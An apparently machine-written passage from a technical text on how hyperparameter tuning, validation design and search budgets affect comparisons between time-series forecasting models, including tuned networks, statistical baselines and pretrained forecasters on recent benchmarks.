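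Random search may be as good as any method for five trials, but readers who see "Bayesian optimisation" will think the search was more efficient than it was. Watanabe's experiments assume budgets of around 200 trials.

### Stopping poor trials early

Successive halving stops weak settings early, since a bad setting can often be recognized long before training ends. Suppose full training takes 27 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The search trains 27 settings for one epoch each. It then trains the best nine until they reach three epochs, the best three of those until they reach nine, and the best one until it reaches 27. The total is $27 + 9 \times 2 + 3 \times 6 + 18 = 81$ epochs, as many as three full trials would take.

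Successive halving can discard a setting that starts slowly but finishes well, such as a low learning rate. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, with fewer settings and longer first rounds in some runs.

Hoffmann (2023), in *Impact of HPO on AutoML Forecasting Ensembles*, compared Hyperband with Bayesian optimisation at Amazon. His ensemble combined ARIMA, ETS and two other methods with two neural networks, DeepAR and MQ-CNN. He tuned only the networks. Across four datasets, Hyperband gave an error 3.1% lower on average than Bayesian optimisation and took 32.7% less tuning time.

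Hoffmann's final configuration used 30 training jobs for tuning. Compared with no tuning, it lowered the ensemble's quantile loss by 9.9% and lengthened the whole process by 65.8%. Whether the gain justifies the extra time depends on how much the retailer values accuracy, and Hoffmann proposes choosing the configuration by explicitly weighting error against time. The average gain per job is also a poor guide to the gain from one more job, since the early trials in a search usually bring most of the improvement.

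### The width of the search space

Two experimenters can run the same number of trials with very different chances of success. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) searched the learning rate of a text classifier between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-1}$ on a logarithmic scale, and their best trial used 0.0008. Suppose that rates between 0.0003 and 0.001 work well. That band spans about half a power of ten, a tenth of the range searched, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of five random trials lands in it.

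An experimenter who already knows to search only between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ has a 76% chance with the same five trials. Searching the wider range would take 14 or 15 trials to do as well. Knowing the narrower range therefore saves about ten trials, but no one's budget includes the experiments that revealed it. Dodge and colleagues see no general way to measure how much past experience has narrowed the ranges for popular models. A new architecture is at a disadvantage unless its inventors spent months finding good settings before the official search began.

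Wide search ranges do not guarantee a fair comparison. In *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned six networks over one shared search space. They built a list of values for each hyperparameter from the lowest and highest in the networks' published configurations, usually adding a step in each direction. The nine lists allow 1,539,648 combinations, but each network got 20 trials per dataset. On weather data, the winning network, Crossformer, had its best result with one epoch of training, the lowest value on the list. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it needed more tuning.

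Language models bring a new kind of prior knowledge to hyperparameter search. Saadallah and colleagues run Bayesian optimisation, then give a language model the results and a description of the dataset and ask it for better settings. They report lower errors than Bayesian optimisation alone on a climate dataset. The language model's training data may well have included other people's advice on learning rates, and a count of trials does not include that prior knowledge either.

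### Validation in time order

A hyperparameter search picks the settings with the lowest validation error, so a flawed validation split will make it choose the wrong ones. When the retailer splits its history by date, it can let the validation input windows include sales from the training period, because a real forecaster would also know those sales.

Splitting the windows at random would give almost every validation window a near-copy in the training data, because windows that start one day apart share 27 of their 28 target days. A network that memorised the training windows would then score well on the validation windows, and the search would favour large networks and long training. The overfitting would become visible only in the test period or after deployment.

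A single validation month is as weak a guide as a single test month. Averaging the error over three successive cut-offs gives a steadier measurement, but if the network trains from scratch at each cut-off, every trial takes about three times as long. With a fixed number of hours, the retailer has to choose between running more trials and measuring each one more reliably.

### The search inside ARIMA and ETS

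Automatic ARIMA and ETS functions also use up a search budget. Each candidate form is a trial, scored by AICc instead of validation error. The functions select a form for each series, whereas a global network with a 15-trial budget gets one setting for all 100,000 products.

Some users go further and choose the hyperparameters of statistical models by forecast error. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Facebook, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each of six models, including ARIMA, Theta and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, on each of their 2,852 infrastructure series, for a total of 342,240 trials. To avoid repeating this search for new series, they trained a neural network to predict good hyperparameters from 40 features of a series, such as its trend and seasonality. The network chose hyperparameters 6 to 20 times faster than the search methods, with comparable accuracy.

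The statistical baseline is tuned even if the experimenter calls only one function, because that function tries several model forms on each series. A fair account gives the number of forms tried per series, the selection criterion and the total time. The number of trials alone would make the statistical method seem to use more computation than it does, since each fit may take a fraction of a second.

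### Budgets in trials and in time

If one forecaster needs 12 minutes per trial and another needs 30 seconds, a one-hour budget allows 5 trials of the slow forecaster or 120 of the fast one. With its default settings, Optuna would sample all 5 of the slow forecaster's configurations at random, but would use TPE to choose 110 of the fast forecaster's 120.

Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier and found that the best one depended on the time available for hyperparameter search. With less than two hours, simple word vectors did best. With between about six hours and a day, adding a pretrained network and leaving its parameters fixed did best. With ten days, fine-tuning that network gave the highest expected accuracy.

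They also give a rule for interpreting results from unequal budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget would not overturn the result, but if the other method wins, the cause could be either the method or its larger budget.

Failed trials complicate budgets counted in trials. Xu and colleagues found that 85% of the trials of TimeMixer, one of their six networks, ran out of memory on electricity data with 321 series, leaving about three usable trials out of 20. TimeMixer came fifth of six on that dataset, after coming first on a smaller one where only 10% of its trials crashed. Its low rank may be due as much to the graphics card's limited memory as to the network. Optuna also ignores failed trials when it chooses new settings, so if the software recorded the crashes as failures, TimeMixer's search never got past its initial random phase.

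A time budget also needs to specify whether it counts device-hours or elapsed time. Five GPUs that each run for an hour use five device-hours but only one hour of elapsed time. If they run five trials of a Bayesian search at once, none of the trials can use the others' results.

### The expected best error after k trials

Researchers usually report only the lowest error a search found, not how many trials it took. Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting, for each number of trials $k$, the best validation result that a random search of that length would reach on average. This curve can be computed from the recorded trials, so it needs no new training.

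Suppose an experimenter ran five random trials of forecaster A and five of forecaster B, with these validation errors:

- A: 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.10
- B: 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90

What would a search of only $k$ trials have found? One answer is to take every possible group of $k$ trials from the recorded $N$, note the lowest error in each group and average. Sort the errors so that $e_{(1)}$ is the lowest. The error $e_{(i)}$ is the lowest in a group if the group contains it and the other $k-1$ members all come from the $N-i$ higher errors. There are $\binom{N-i}{k-1}$ such groups out of $\binom{N}{k}$, so the expected best error is

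$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, e_{(i)}.$$

For $k = 2$ there are ten pairs. The lowest error overall is the lower of the two in four pairs, the second lowest in three, the third lowest in two and the fourth lowest in one. A's average lowest error is therefore $(4 \times 0.80 + 3 \times 0.90 + 2 \times 0.95 + 1 \times 1.00)/10 = 0.880$. For $k = 3$ the weights are 6, 3 and 1, and A's average is $(6 \times 0.80 + 3 \times 0.90 + 0.95)/10 = 0.845$.

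| Trials | A | B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.880 | B |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.870 | B |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.865 | A |
| 4 | 0.820 | 0.862 | A |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.860 | A |

B is easy to tune, since every setting works about equally well. A has one excellent setting and several poor ones, so it needs more trials. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real classifiers. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets up to about ten trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with larger budgets.

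The horizontal axis can also show total compute. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) multiply the number of trials by the average compute per trial. If A takes 12 minutes per trial and B takes 30 seconds, A needs 36 minutes to reach an expected error of 0.845. B finishes its five trials in two and a half minutes, with an expected error of 0.860. The curve covers only the trials that were run, so it cannot show whether B would improve if it also had 36 minutes.

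The formula assumes independent trials, as in random search. In TPE, the settings depend on earlier results, so the order matters and regrouping the trials is not valid. For a Bayesian search, the experimenter would have to repeat the whole search with new seeds.

### The correction of the estimator

Dodge and colleagues' original formula in 2019 was slightly different. It drew the $k$ trials with replacement, so the same recorded trial could appear more than once in a group. The weight on $e_{(i)}$ is then

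$$\frac{(N-i+1)^k - (N-i)^k}{N^k}.$$

For A with $k = 5$, this gives 0.837, although the five actual trials found 0.80, because many of the imagined groups of five contain repeats and miss the best trial. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimate is biased towards worse results, and proposed drawing without replacement, which removes the bias. In simulations based on two document classifiers with 25 trials each, the original estimate, averaged over many samples, ranked the wrong classifier first for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

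Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that bias is only part of the error, because an unbiased estimate can still vary widely between sets of trials. They ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers, repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials and checked which classifier each formula ranked higher. The unbiased formula ranked the wrong classifier higher more often than the original formula did, and they still recommend the original.

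The disagreement matters most when $k$ is close to $N$. At $k = N$ the unbiased estimate is the lowest error found, so one lucky trial can determine it. When $k$ is much smaller than $N$, the two formulas nearly agree. An experimenter comparing forecasters at a budget of 15 trials would therefore do better to run 50 or more.

With few trials, neither curve is reliable. Lourie and colleagues took different samples of 25 trials from the same two classifiers that Tang and colleagues had used. One sample showed one classifier overtaking the other, and another sample showed that it never did. They developed confidence bands that contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. The bands start from the share of settings whose error lies below any given value. A standard inequality locates that share, with 95% confidence, to within

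$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

or 27 percentage points after 25 trials and 61 points after 5. Lourie and colleagues use a method with tighter limits at the extremes, where the best trials lie, but five trials per forecaster, as in the example of A and B, would still prove very little.

They suggest a rule of thumb for comparing two methods. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands do not overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the range. With 48 trials of each model, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget they examined.

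### Overfitting to the validation period

The lowest validation error in a search also tends to understate the chosen setting's future error. Suppose all the settings are equally good, with a true MASE of 0.90, and the measured validation errors vary around that value by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of 5 measured errors will be about 0.877 on average, the lowest of 15 about 0.865 and the lowest of 120 about 0.849. The lowest validation error falls as more settings are tried, but the chosen setting will still have a MASE of 0.90 on average in the test period.

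This is a separate problem from the one Tang and colleagues corrected. Their formula is unbiased for the best *validation* result of a search, but that result is itself too optimistic about future data. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that, in most cases of interest, there is no unbiased estimator of the best setting's true performance. A tuned method's best result can therefore beat a baseline without the method being better. To show that it is better, the experimenter has to test the chosen setting on a period not used to choose it.

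The retailer has some protection, because errors specific to one product largely cancel over 100,000 products. Errors caused by a heatwave or a national promotion do not cancel, because they affect many products at once. Longer validation periods and more cut-offs help against such shared shocks, as does limiting the number of trials when the differences between settings are small compared with the noise.

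Models with nearly the same validation error can also produce very different forecasts. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 19 kinds of network on 11 datasets and compared those with nearly the same error. The networks' forecasts often followed different paths, and some predicted a rise where others predicted a fall. If the top two settings differ by only 0.001 in validation error, the retailer has no good reason to prefer one based on the search alone and can choose using other criteria, such as running cost.

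### Opposite conclusions from different searches

In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show that an honest search can support either of two contradictory conclusions. They trained an image classifier with three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and heavy ball, which is SGD with momentum, use the same step size for every parameter, while Adam adapts it to each one.

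In the first experiment, they repeated an earlier, widely cited study. When they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, both SGD and heavy ball were more accurate than Adam. All three optimisers performed about equally well once the search also included $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam's formula that most users never change. The confidence intervals measured only the variation between runs with the chosen settings, so they did not reflect the effect of choosing a different search space.

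A reasonable objection to the second, wider search is that it may have succeeded by turning Adam into heavy ball. Adam divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size plus $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is very large, as in the range that Cooper and colleagues eventually used, the divisor is almost the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves much like heavy ball. The first conclusion would still not hold for tuned Adam, but the objection shows that the search space is part of the definition of the method.

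Cooper and colleagues propose a way to guard against contradictory conclusions from random search. The experimenter runs several times as many trials as usual, splits them into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They proved that this prevents contradictions within a given time budget, provided the allowed search distributions are not too different. In their experiments they used a looser version, running 200 trials per optimiser and repeatedly drawing small samples from them. About 79% of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD was no better than Adam. An experimenter who required 75% agreement would accept this conclusion, but one who required 80% would draw none.

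The experiment used images, but the same problem can arise in forecasting. A search that tunes the learning rate and fixes the look-back window at 96 steps could favour one network, while a search that tunes both could favour another. Adding a third trial is enough to reverse the ranking of forecasters A and B.

### What a report of a search must state

Dodge and colleagues checked fifty language-processing papers from a 2018 conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 14% named the search method, 10% the number of trials and 8% the ranges. A reader can rerun the final model with the best settings, but cannot judge whether the comparison was fair without the other details. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's doctoral thesis, adds that reproducibility does not protect against a misleading search, since rerunning it gives the same misleading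 answer.

For each forecaster, including the statistical ones, a report should give:

- the hyperparameters searched, their ranges and scales, the values of those left fixed, and how the experimenter chose the ranges, including any earlier trials;
- the search method, the software version and the number of random trials at the start;
- the number of trials completed, stopped early and crashed, with the total device-hours and the hardware;
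- the validation dates, the error measure and the rule for choosing the winner;
- the validation error of every trial, and both the validation and test errors of the chosen setting.

The full list of validation errors is most useful for later comparisons, because with random search a reader can use it to draw the expected-best curve for any smaller budget. For the retailer's network, the rest could fit in a few lines. The search ran 40 trials with TPE in a named version of Optuna, the first ten at random. The learning rate ranged from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ on a logarithmic scale and the look-back window from 28 to 112 days, with both ranges taken from a pilot of 12 trials. Of the 40 trials, 36 completed and four ran out of memory. The search took eight hours on one named GPU, plus the time for the pilot. The lowest average MASE over three 28-day validation periods was 0.86, and the test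 MASE was 0.89.

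## How tuning changes the ranking of forecasters

Papers that introduce a forecasting network usually report that it beats its predecessors, often by only a few percent. Better hyperparameters can change a model's error by more than that. Several research groups have therefore rerun well-known comparisons after tuning every model by the same procedure, and much of the published ranking among trained networks disappeared. The best pretrained forecasters stayed ahead of tuned baselines in a large benchmark from 2026, although that benchmark also has faults.

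### Five leading networks on equal terms

Much of the research on trained networks concerns long-term forecasting, which usually means predicting 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes this research as a game in which models compete on fixed datasets and the one with the lowest squared or absolute error wins.

In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tuned eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks. They found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure could alter which model looked best.

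The first version of the study, *Position* (2025), describes the experiment for five models. DLinear is little more than a linear regression on the look-back window, and the other four, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, are networks. PatchTST had the lowest squared error in 87.5% of its developers' comparisons, and TimeMixer did in 93.8% of its own developers' comparisons.

Brigato and colleagues used a budget of 40 trials with Optuna's TPE sampler and stopped weak trials early by successive halving. The search covered look-back windows from 96 to 512 steps, learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to 0.1, network widths from 16 to 512 and one to five layers. TimeMixer needed so much memory that they limited it to a width of 128 and three layers. They then trained the best setting with three random seeds. The table shows the results, averaged over the four horizons. MotorImagery is a dataset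 of brain signals.

| Model | Average rank | Mean squared error, 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3.21 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| PatchTST | 2.93 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| TimeXer | 2.93 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| iTransformer | 2.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| TimeMixer | 3.00 | 2,408 | 2,593 |

Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3, and these five come close to that. Their average errors differ considerably, mostly because of two datasets. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error is less than half that of any other model, which gives it a 20% lead over TimeXer across all 14 datasets. Without MotorImagery, the lead is less than 1%. TimeMixer's very large average error comes from the exchange-rate data, where at least one of its training runs went badly wrong.

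Brigato and colleagues also dropped one horizon at a time from six common datasets. The first row below covers all four horizons and is derived from their results for each dataset.

| Horizon removed | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.386 | TimeXer, narrowly |
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
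| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

Three different models can win, depending on which horizon is left out. DLinear's win is weak evidence, because it wins when the 336-step horizon is removed, which probably removes a bad result on one dataset. Its error, calculated from the averages, was about 0.68 at 336 steps and only 0.47 at 720 steps, although forecasts further ahead are normally harder. The other three models are so close together that almost any change could reorder them.

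### How much tuning is worth

Tuning had a larger effect than the choice between those three networks. On weather data with a 96-step horizon, DLinear's squared error was 0.198 with the settings the benchmark applies to every model, and it fell 15%, to 0.168, after Brigato and colleagues tuned the model. In earlier papers, its error went from 0.196 to 0.176.

To be fair, the benchmark's shared settings gave every model a look-back window of 96 steps. But the DLinear paper had already shown that DLinear underfits with fewer than 336 steps, so the equal settings put it at a known disadvantage. The TimeMixer paper compared models both ways, and TimeMixer's share of wins fell from 93.8% under shared settings to 81.2% with every model tuned.

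Researchers can also change a ranking after the runs are finished. iTransformer had the lowest squared error in 33.3% of its developers' comparisons. Four of their datasets, known as ETT, are similar records from electricity transformers. When the developers averaged those four into one, iTransformer's share of wins rose to 71.4%.

To show how easily a new model can look like the best, Brigato and colleagues built one, iPatch, from parts of iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of six models, 3.07, and the second-lowest average error, which would normally be enough for a paper. They then applied a Friedman test and found that ranks at least this uneven would occur 95% of the time if all the models were equally good.

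iPatch did beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues count as a significant improvement. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Between two equally good models, one or the other would win at least 11 of 14 datasets 5.7% of the time, and they compared 15 pairs of models.

With only 14 datasets, the Friedman test would miss moderate differences between the models, so it does not prove that they are interchangeable. Some differences on single datasets are large. TimeXer's average squared error on benzene concentrations was 0.092, against 0.008 for DLinear. A user with one dataset can gain a lot from choosing well, but an overall ranking is little help with that choice.

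### The look-back window

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues report in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that most long-term forecasting studies fix the look-back window at 96 steps for every model and dataset, often without giving a reason.

The time covered by 96 steps depends on the data. In the weather dataset, which has a reading every ten minutes, 96 steps cover 16 hours, so the input doesn't reach back to the same time the day before. In hourly electricity data they cover four days, so the input for a Monday forecast doesn't include the previous Monday. A window of 336 hourly steps covers two full weeks.

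A short window harms some networks more than others. PatchTST and DLinear forecast each series from its own past only, while iTransformer and Crossformer combine information from all the series in a dataset, which can partly make up for a short history. Fixing the window at 96 steps therefore tends to favour networks that combine information across series.

Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned each model's window length, choosing among 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps. They ran 20 Optuna trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, and averaged most results over five seeds. Where a network allowed it, they tested one version that used all series and one that used only each series' own past. Tuning selected the 96-step window 11% of the time for the versions that used only a series' own past, and 96 or 192 steps 55% of the time for the versions that used all series.

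Window length can reverse a comparison even between two networks that both use all the series. On weather data, Crossformer was clearly more accurate than TimeMixer with a window of 96 steps and less accurate with one of 336. Abdelmalak and colleagues retuned the other hyperparameters at each window length, so settings that happened to suit one length cannot explain the reversal.

They then compared ten versions of six networks on seven standard datasets, including electricity, traffic and weather, and on six simulated systems. The simulated systems, such as a double pendulum, have equations that produce chaotic motion and tie the variables closely together. The table gives average ranks out of ten for the best-known version of each network.

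| Network | Uses the other series | Standard datasets | Chaotic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | No | 2.14 | 5.17 |
| DLinear | No | 5.43 | 9.83 |
| iTransformer | Yes | 5.86 | 5.17 |
| TimeMixer | Yes | 6.57 | 3.30 |
| Crossformer | Yes | 8.14 | 1.50 |

Crossformer ranks last of these five on the standard datasets but first on the chaotic ones. PatchTST, an older network that newer ones had reportedly beaten, has the best average rank of all ten versions on the standard datasets.

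This result is compatible with the finding that no model is consistently best. Ranks don't show how large the differences are. On one hourly dataset, for example, PatchTST's squared error was 0.422 and DLinear's was 0.423. PatchTST also did well on several of the same datasets in Brigato and colleagues' experiment, but the additional datasets kept it from leading overall. The ranks on the standard datasets are also less reliable because Abdelmalak and colleagues' graphics cards ran out of memory in some electricity and traffic experiments, and they filled some of the gaps with results from the TimeMixer paper.

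They attribute the reversal to the links between series. In a statistical test of whether one series helps to predict another, these links were much stronger in the chaotic systems than in the standard data. Model versions that used the other series beat versions that did not in 18 of 24 comparisons on the chaotic systems, but lost 21 of 28 on the standard data.

Their own results suggest that this explains only part of Crossformer's success. The version of Crossformer that ignores the other series came second on the chaotic systems, with an average rank of 2.50. Adding the other series lowered its error by 0.2% to 8.5%. Even without them, its error was 15% to 32% below PatchTST's, so most of Crossformer's advantage must come from something else in its design or tuning.

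### Do periodic datasets flatter complex models?

The standard datasets may favour one kind of model. Saqur and colleagues (2026) argue that strongly periodic datasets make complex models look better than they are. Electricity use and traffic, for example, follow daily and weekly cycles. A large network can learn such cycles very well, but that does not show that it would forecast well on data without them.

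Two earlier benchmarks, TFB and BasicTS+, support the same conclusion. According to Brigato and colleagues, both recommend transformers for data with clear patterns, and linear models for data with strong trends, shifting behaviour or no clear pattern. If so, a benchmark made up mostly of electricity and traffic data would overstate how well transformers forecast exchange rates.

Brigato and colleagues tested the BasicTS+ recommendation on two datasets. PatchTST, a transformer, had a lower error than DLinear both on pedestrian counts, which have a clear pattern, and on exchange rates, which do not. They point out that BasicTS+ had left PatchTST out of the analysis behind its recommendation. They also acknowledge that two datasets are too few to settle the question.

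The results on chaotic systems are the best evidence against Saqur and colleagues' argument. These systems have no fixed cycle to memorise, yet the complex networks' lead over a linear model was much larger on them than on the periodic data. DLinear's error was 45% to 118% higher than Crossformer's on the chaotic systems, whereas on the standard datasets DLinear often came close to the best network. Periodic data seem to help simple models too, provided the look-back window is long enough to contain the cycle.

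A network that forecasts simulated chaotic data well may still have little advantage on exchange rates. Exact equations generate every value in the simulations, so a flexible network has precise rules to learn. Exchange rates also lack a clear cycle, but they contain far more noise and perhaps no stable rule.

A complex model's advantage over a simple one seems to depend on whether the data contain structure that only the complex model can learn. Periodicity alone is a poor guide to whether such structure exists. A benchmark can check for it by including a linear model with a tuned look-back window. If a complex network beats that model by a wide margin on periodic data, it has learned more than the cycle. Beating only a model whose window is shorter than the cycle shows very little.

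### Tuned baselines against pretrained forecasters

The experiments so far compare trained networks with each other. Tuning could matter even more in comparisons with zero-shot pretrained forecasters, because it can help only the models they are compared with.

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) bases its conclusion about time series on long-horizon forecasting tests on eight standard datasets, including electricity, traffic, weather and the four ETT datasets. These conditions suit models that learn from the target data, since seven of the datasets have at least 8,000 training windows each. The eighth, on influenza-like illness, has 69 training windows and only two validation windows, so it is hard to tell from the validation error whether a setting is good or just lucky. The paper also predates most of the pretrained forecasters that now lead the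 benchmarks, such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5.

Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) make the opposite case with newer models in *TempusBench*, arguing that earlier benchmarks lack a consistent tuning procedure and are therefore unfair to models such as XGBoost. Their benchmark tunes every model that has hyperparameters. It slides a window along each series, fits the model with every listed combination of settings, and keeps the combination with the lowest average absolute error on the validation parts. Pretrained forecasters run without tuning.

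The table shows selected results on tasks with a single series. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other 52 models in which it has the lower MASE. The skill score is also based on MASE.

| Model | Type | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Pretrained | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained | 73.4% | 62.8% |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| N-HiTS | Trained network | 55.4% | 41.5% |
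| ARIMA | Statistical | 42.1% | 15.5% |
| Exponential smoothing | Statistical | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 36.5% | −5.6% |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 29.7% | 0% |
| Theta | Statistical | 21.9% | −62.2% |
| Sundial | Pretrained | 3.1% | −9,043% |

Pretrained models take the first 21 places in the overall ranking. The best tuned model, N-HiTS, is 22nd. On this evidence, the top pretrained forecasters' lead does not come from comparing them with untuned baselines.

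However, several pretrained families, including Tiny Time Mixers and MOMENT, rank below ARIMA. The order of the top models depends on the measure. TiRex wins more comparisons than Chronos-2, but their skill scores are almost the same.

Results are less one-sided on tasks with covariates. Prophet, a model from Meta that adds a trend, seasonal cycles and holiday effects, has a skill score of 66.5%, slightly above Chronos-2 at 63.8%. ARIMA reaches 60.7%, while TiRex falls to 42.5%. Chronos-2 still has a much higher win rate than Prophet, 79.3% against 64.6%. A model with a higher win rate can have a lower skill score if its few losses are large. TabPFN-TS, which adapts a pretrained model for tabular data, beats both Prophet and Chronos-2 on both measures.

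### Results that look like faults

Some of the TempusBench results are too bad to be credible. Sundial's skill score implies a typical error about 91 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. The benchmark caps this ratio at 100 on each task, so Sundial must have been at or near the cap on almost every task. A weak model would not normally fail this way, but a model would if someone had forgotten to convert its outputs back to the original units. Sundial won about 48% of its comparisons on fev-bench but 3% on TempusBench. The two benchmarks compare different sets of models, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

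Theta's results are also suspicious. The method averages an extended straight-line trend with a simple exponential smoothing forecast, so it should rarely make very large errors. Yet its typical error was 62% above that of seasonal naive on single series and about 37 times as high on tasks with covariates. Goktas and colleagues write that the extreme scores of Theta, Sundial and N-HiTS on covariate tasks need a separate discussion of failure modes. The published results also show identical scores on every measure for two sizes of a pretrained model called Time-MoE, with 50 million and 200 million parameters. Two different networks should not produce the same errors, so the software may have loaded the same one twice or replaced both with a fallback forecast.

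These faults barely affect the top of the ranking. Even if TiRex had beaten Sundial and Theta on every task, leaving both out would lower its win rate only from 75.1% to about 74.1%. Less obvious faults may also affect the baselines in the middle of the ranking.

XGBoost is the most important example because Goktas and colleagues single it out as a model that other benchmarks treat unfairly. Even after tuning, its skill score is slightly below zero. One likely reason is that decision trees predict from averages of values in their training data, so they cannot follow a rising series much beyond its past maximum. Some of the single-series tasks use synthetic data with a steady upward trend. Differencing would largely solve this problem, but tuning the trees' depth or learning rate would not. The paper does not print its search grids, so readers cannot tell whether they included differencing.

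The 26 single-series tasks that the paper lists also provide less independent evidence than 26 distinct tasks would, because four of them repeat another task with the same data, history length and horizon under a different label. German house prices, for instance, appear once as quarterly data and once as sales data.

In the earlier workshop version of *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2025), seasonal naive had a win rate of 58.5% on percentage error, ahead of the pretrained models Moirai at 49.7% and Chronos at 40.3%. In the 2026 version, seasonal naive has a win rate of 29.8% on the same measure, and every version of Chronos is above 57%. Goktas and colleagues had added more than 30 models, shortened the longest horizon from 1,000 steps to 64, and switched from squared to absolute error for selecting hyperparameters. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear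 which of them caused the reversal.

### What recent comparisons tune

A table in TempusBench marks GIFT-Eval and five other benchmarks as having no automatic tuning. This is misleading for GIFT-Eval, because Aksu and colleagues tuned the trained networks. Recent comparisons differ more in what they tune, and how thoroughly, than in whether they tune. The last column below gives the chance that a purely random search of the stated length finds at least one setting in the best tenth of the search space.

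| Comparison | What the experimenters tuned | Search | Chance of a top-tenth setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial forecasting study with 918 runs (2026) | Networks | 5 trials | 41% |
| GIFT-Eval | Trained networks | 15 trials per configuration | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues' shared search space | Six networks | 20 trials per dataset | 88% |
| Abdelmalak and colleagues | Six networks, including the look-back window | 20 trials per dataset and horizon | 88% |
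| Brigato and colleagues, first version | Five models, including the look-back window | 40 trials | 99% |
| fev-bench | Data transformations for tree models | Grid search | Depends on the grid |
| Goktas and colleagues | Every model with hyperparameters | Every listed combination, for each task | Depends on the list |

The percentages are only a rough guide to quality, because even the best tenth of the configurations in a badly chosen search space may forecast poorly. Abdelmalak and colleagues searched learning rates over five powers of ten, along with the window length, the width, the number of layers and several other settings. Twenty trials cover that space thinly, and a random search would try each of the five window lengths about four times.

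The financial study avoids the unequal tuning it criticises in other work, but with only five trials, a network could lose simply because none of them found a good setting for it.

Only some of these comparisons, such as fev-bench, treat data preparation as something to tune. A benchmark can therefore tune every hyperparameter and still omit the transformation that would most improve a baseline.

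### Which rankings survive

One way to judge a ranking is to compare the gaps between models with the gains that better tuning can bring. On Brigato and colleagues' six common datasets, TimeXer, PatchTST and iTransformer are less than 1% apart. Tuning lowered DLinear's error by 15% on one dataset, and Hoffmann's tuning at Amazon lowered an ensemble's loss by about 10%. A 1% advantage is therefore no reason to prefer one trained network over another, unless both were tuned thoroughly and the result holds on other datasets.

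The gap between the best pretrained and the best tuned models is much wider. On TempusBench's single series, N-HiTS would have to lower its typical error by another 39% to match TiRex. On fev-bench, the ensemble of statistical models would have to lower its error by 23% to match Chronos-2. Hyperparameter tuning rarely lowers error that much once a model works reasonably well. But on TempusBench's covariate tasks, Prophet and Chronos-2 are close enough for tuning to decide the order.

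Better data preparation could do more to narrow the pretrained models' lead. In Padilha and colleagues' experiment, the right transformations brought XGBoost to within about 3% of Chronos-2. Chronos-2 still came first, but ordinary tuning might close that gap. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on TempusBench or fev-bench.

The evidence for pretrained models is also strongest at short horizons. TempusBench forecasts at most 64 steps ahead, and some of its series have only a few hundred observations. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* covers long horizons and datasets with thousands of training windows, which give a trained network much more to learn from, so both results can be correct. A retailer forecasting 28 days of sales across 100,000 related series has a horizon closer to TempusBench's but more series to train on than either comparison offers,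 so it would have to test a tuned network on its own data.

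## What a pretrained forecaster brings from before the comparison

A retailer who downloads a pretrained forecaster can use it with almost no tuning or training, but the developer did both before release. The developer pretrained the model, chose its architecture and training data by experiment, and may have picked the final version by its scores on public benchmarks. The usual argument for zero-shot forecasting, that it needs no tuning or training, also assumes that the pretraining data did not contain the test series.

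### The leading models in late 2026

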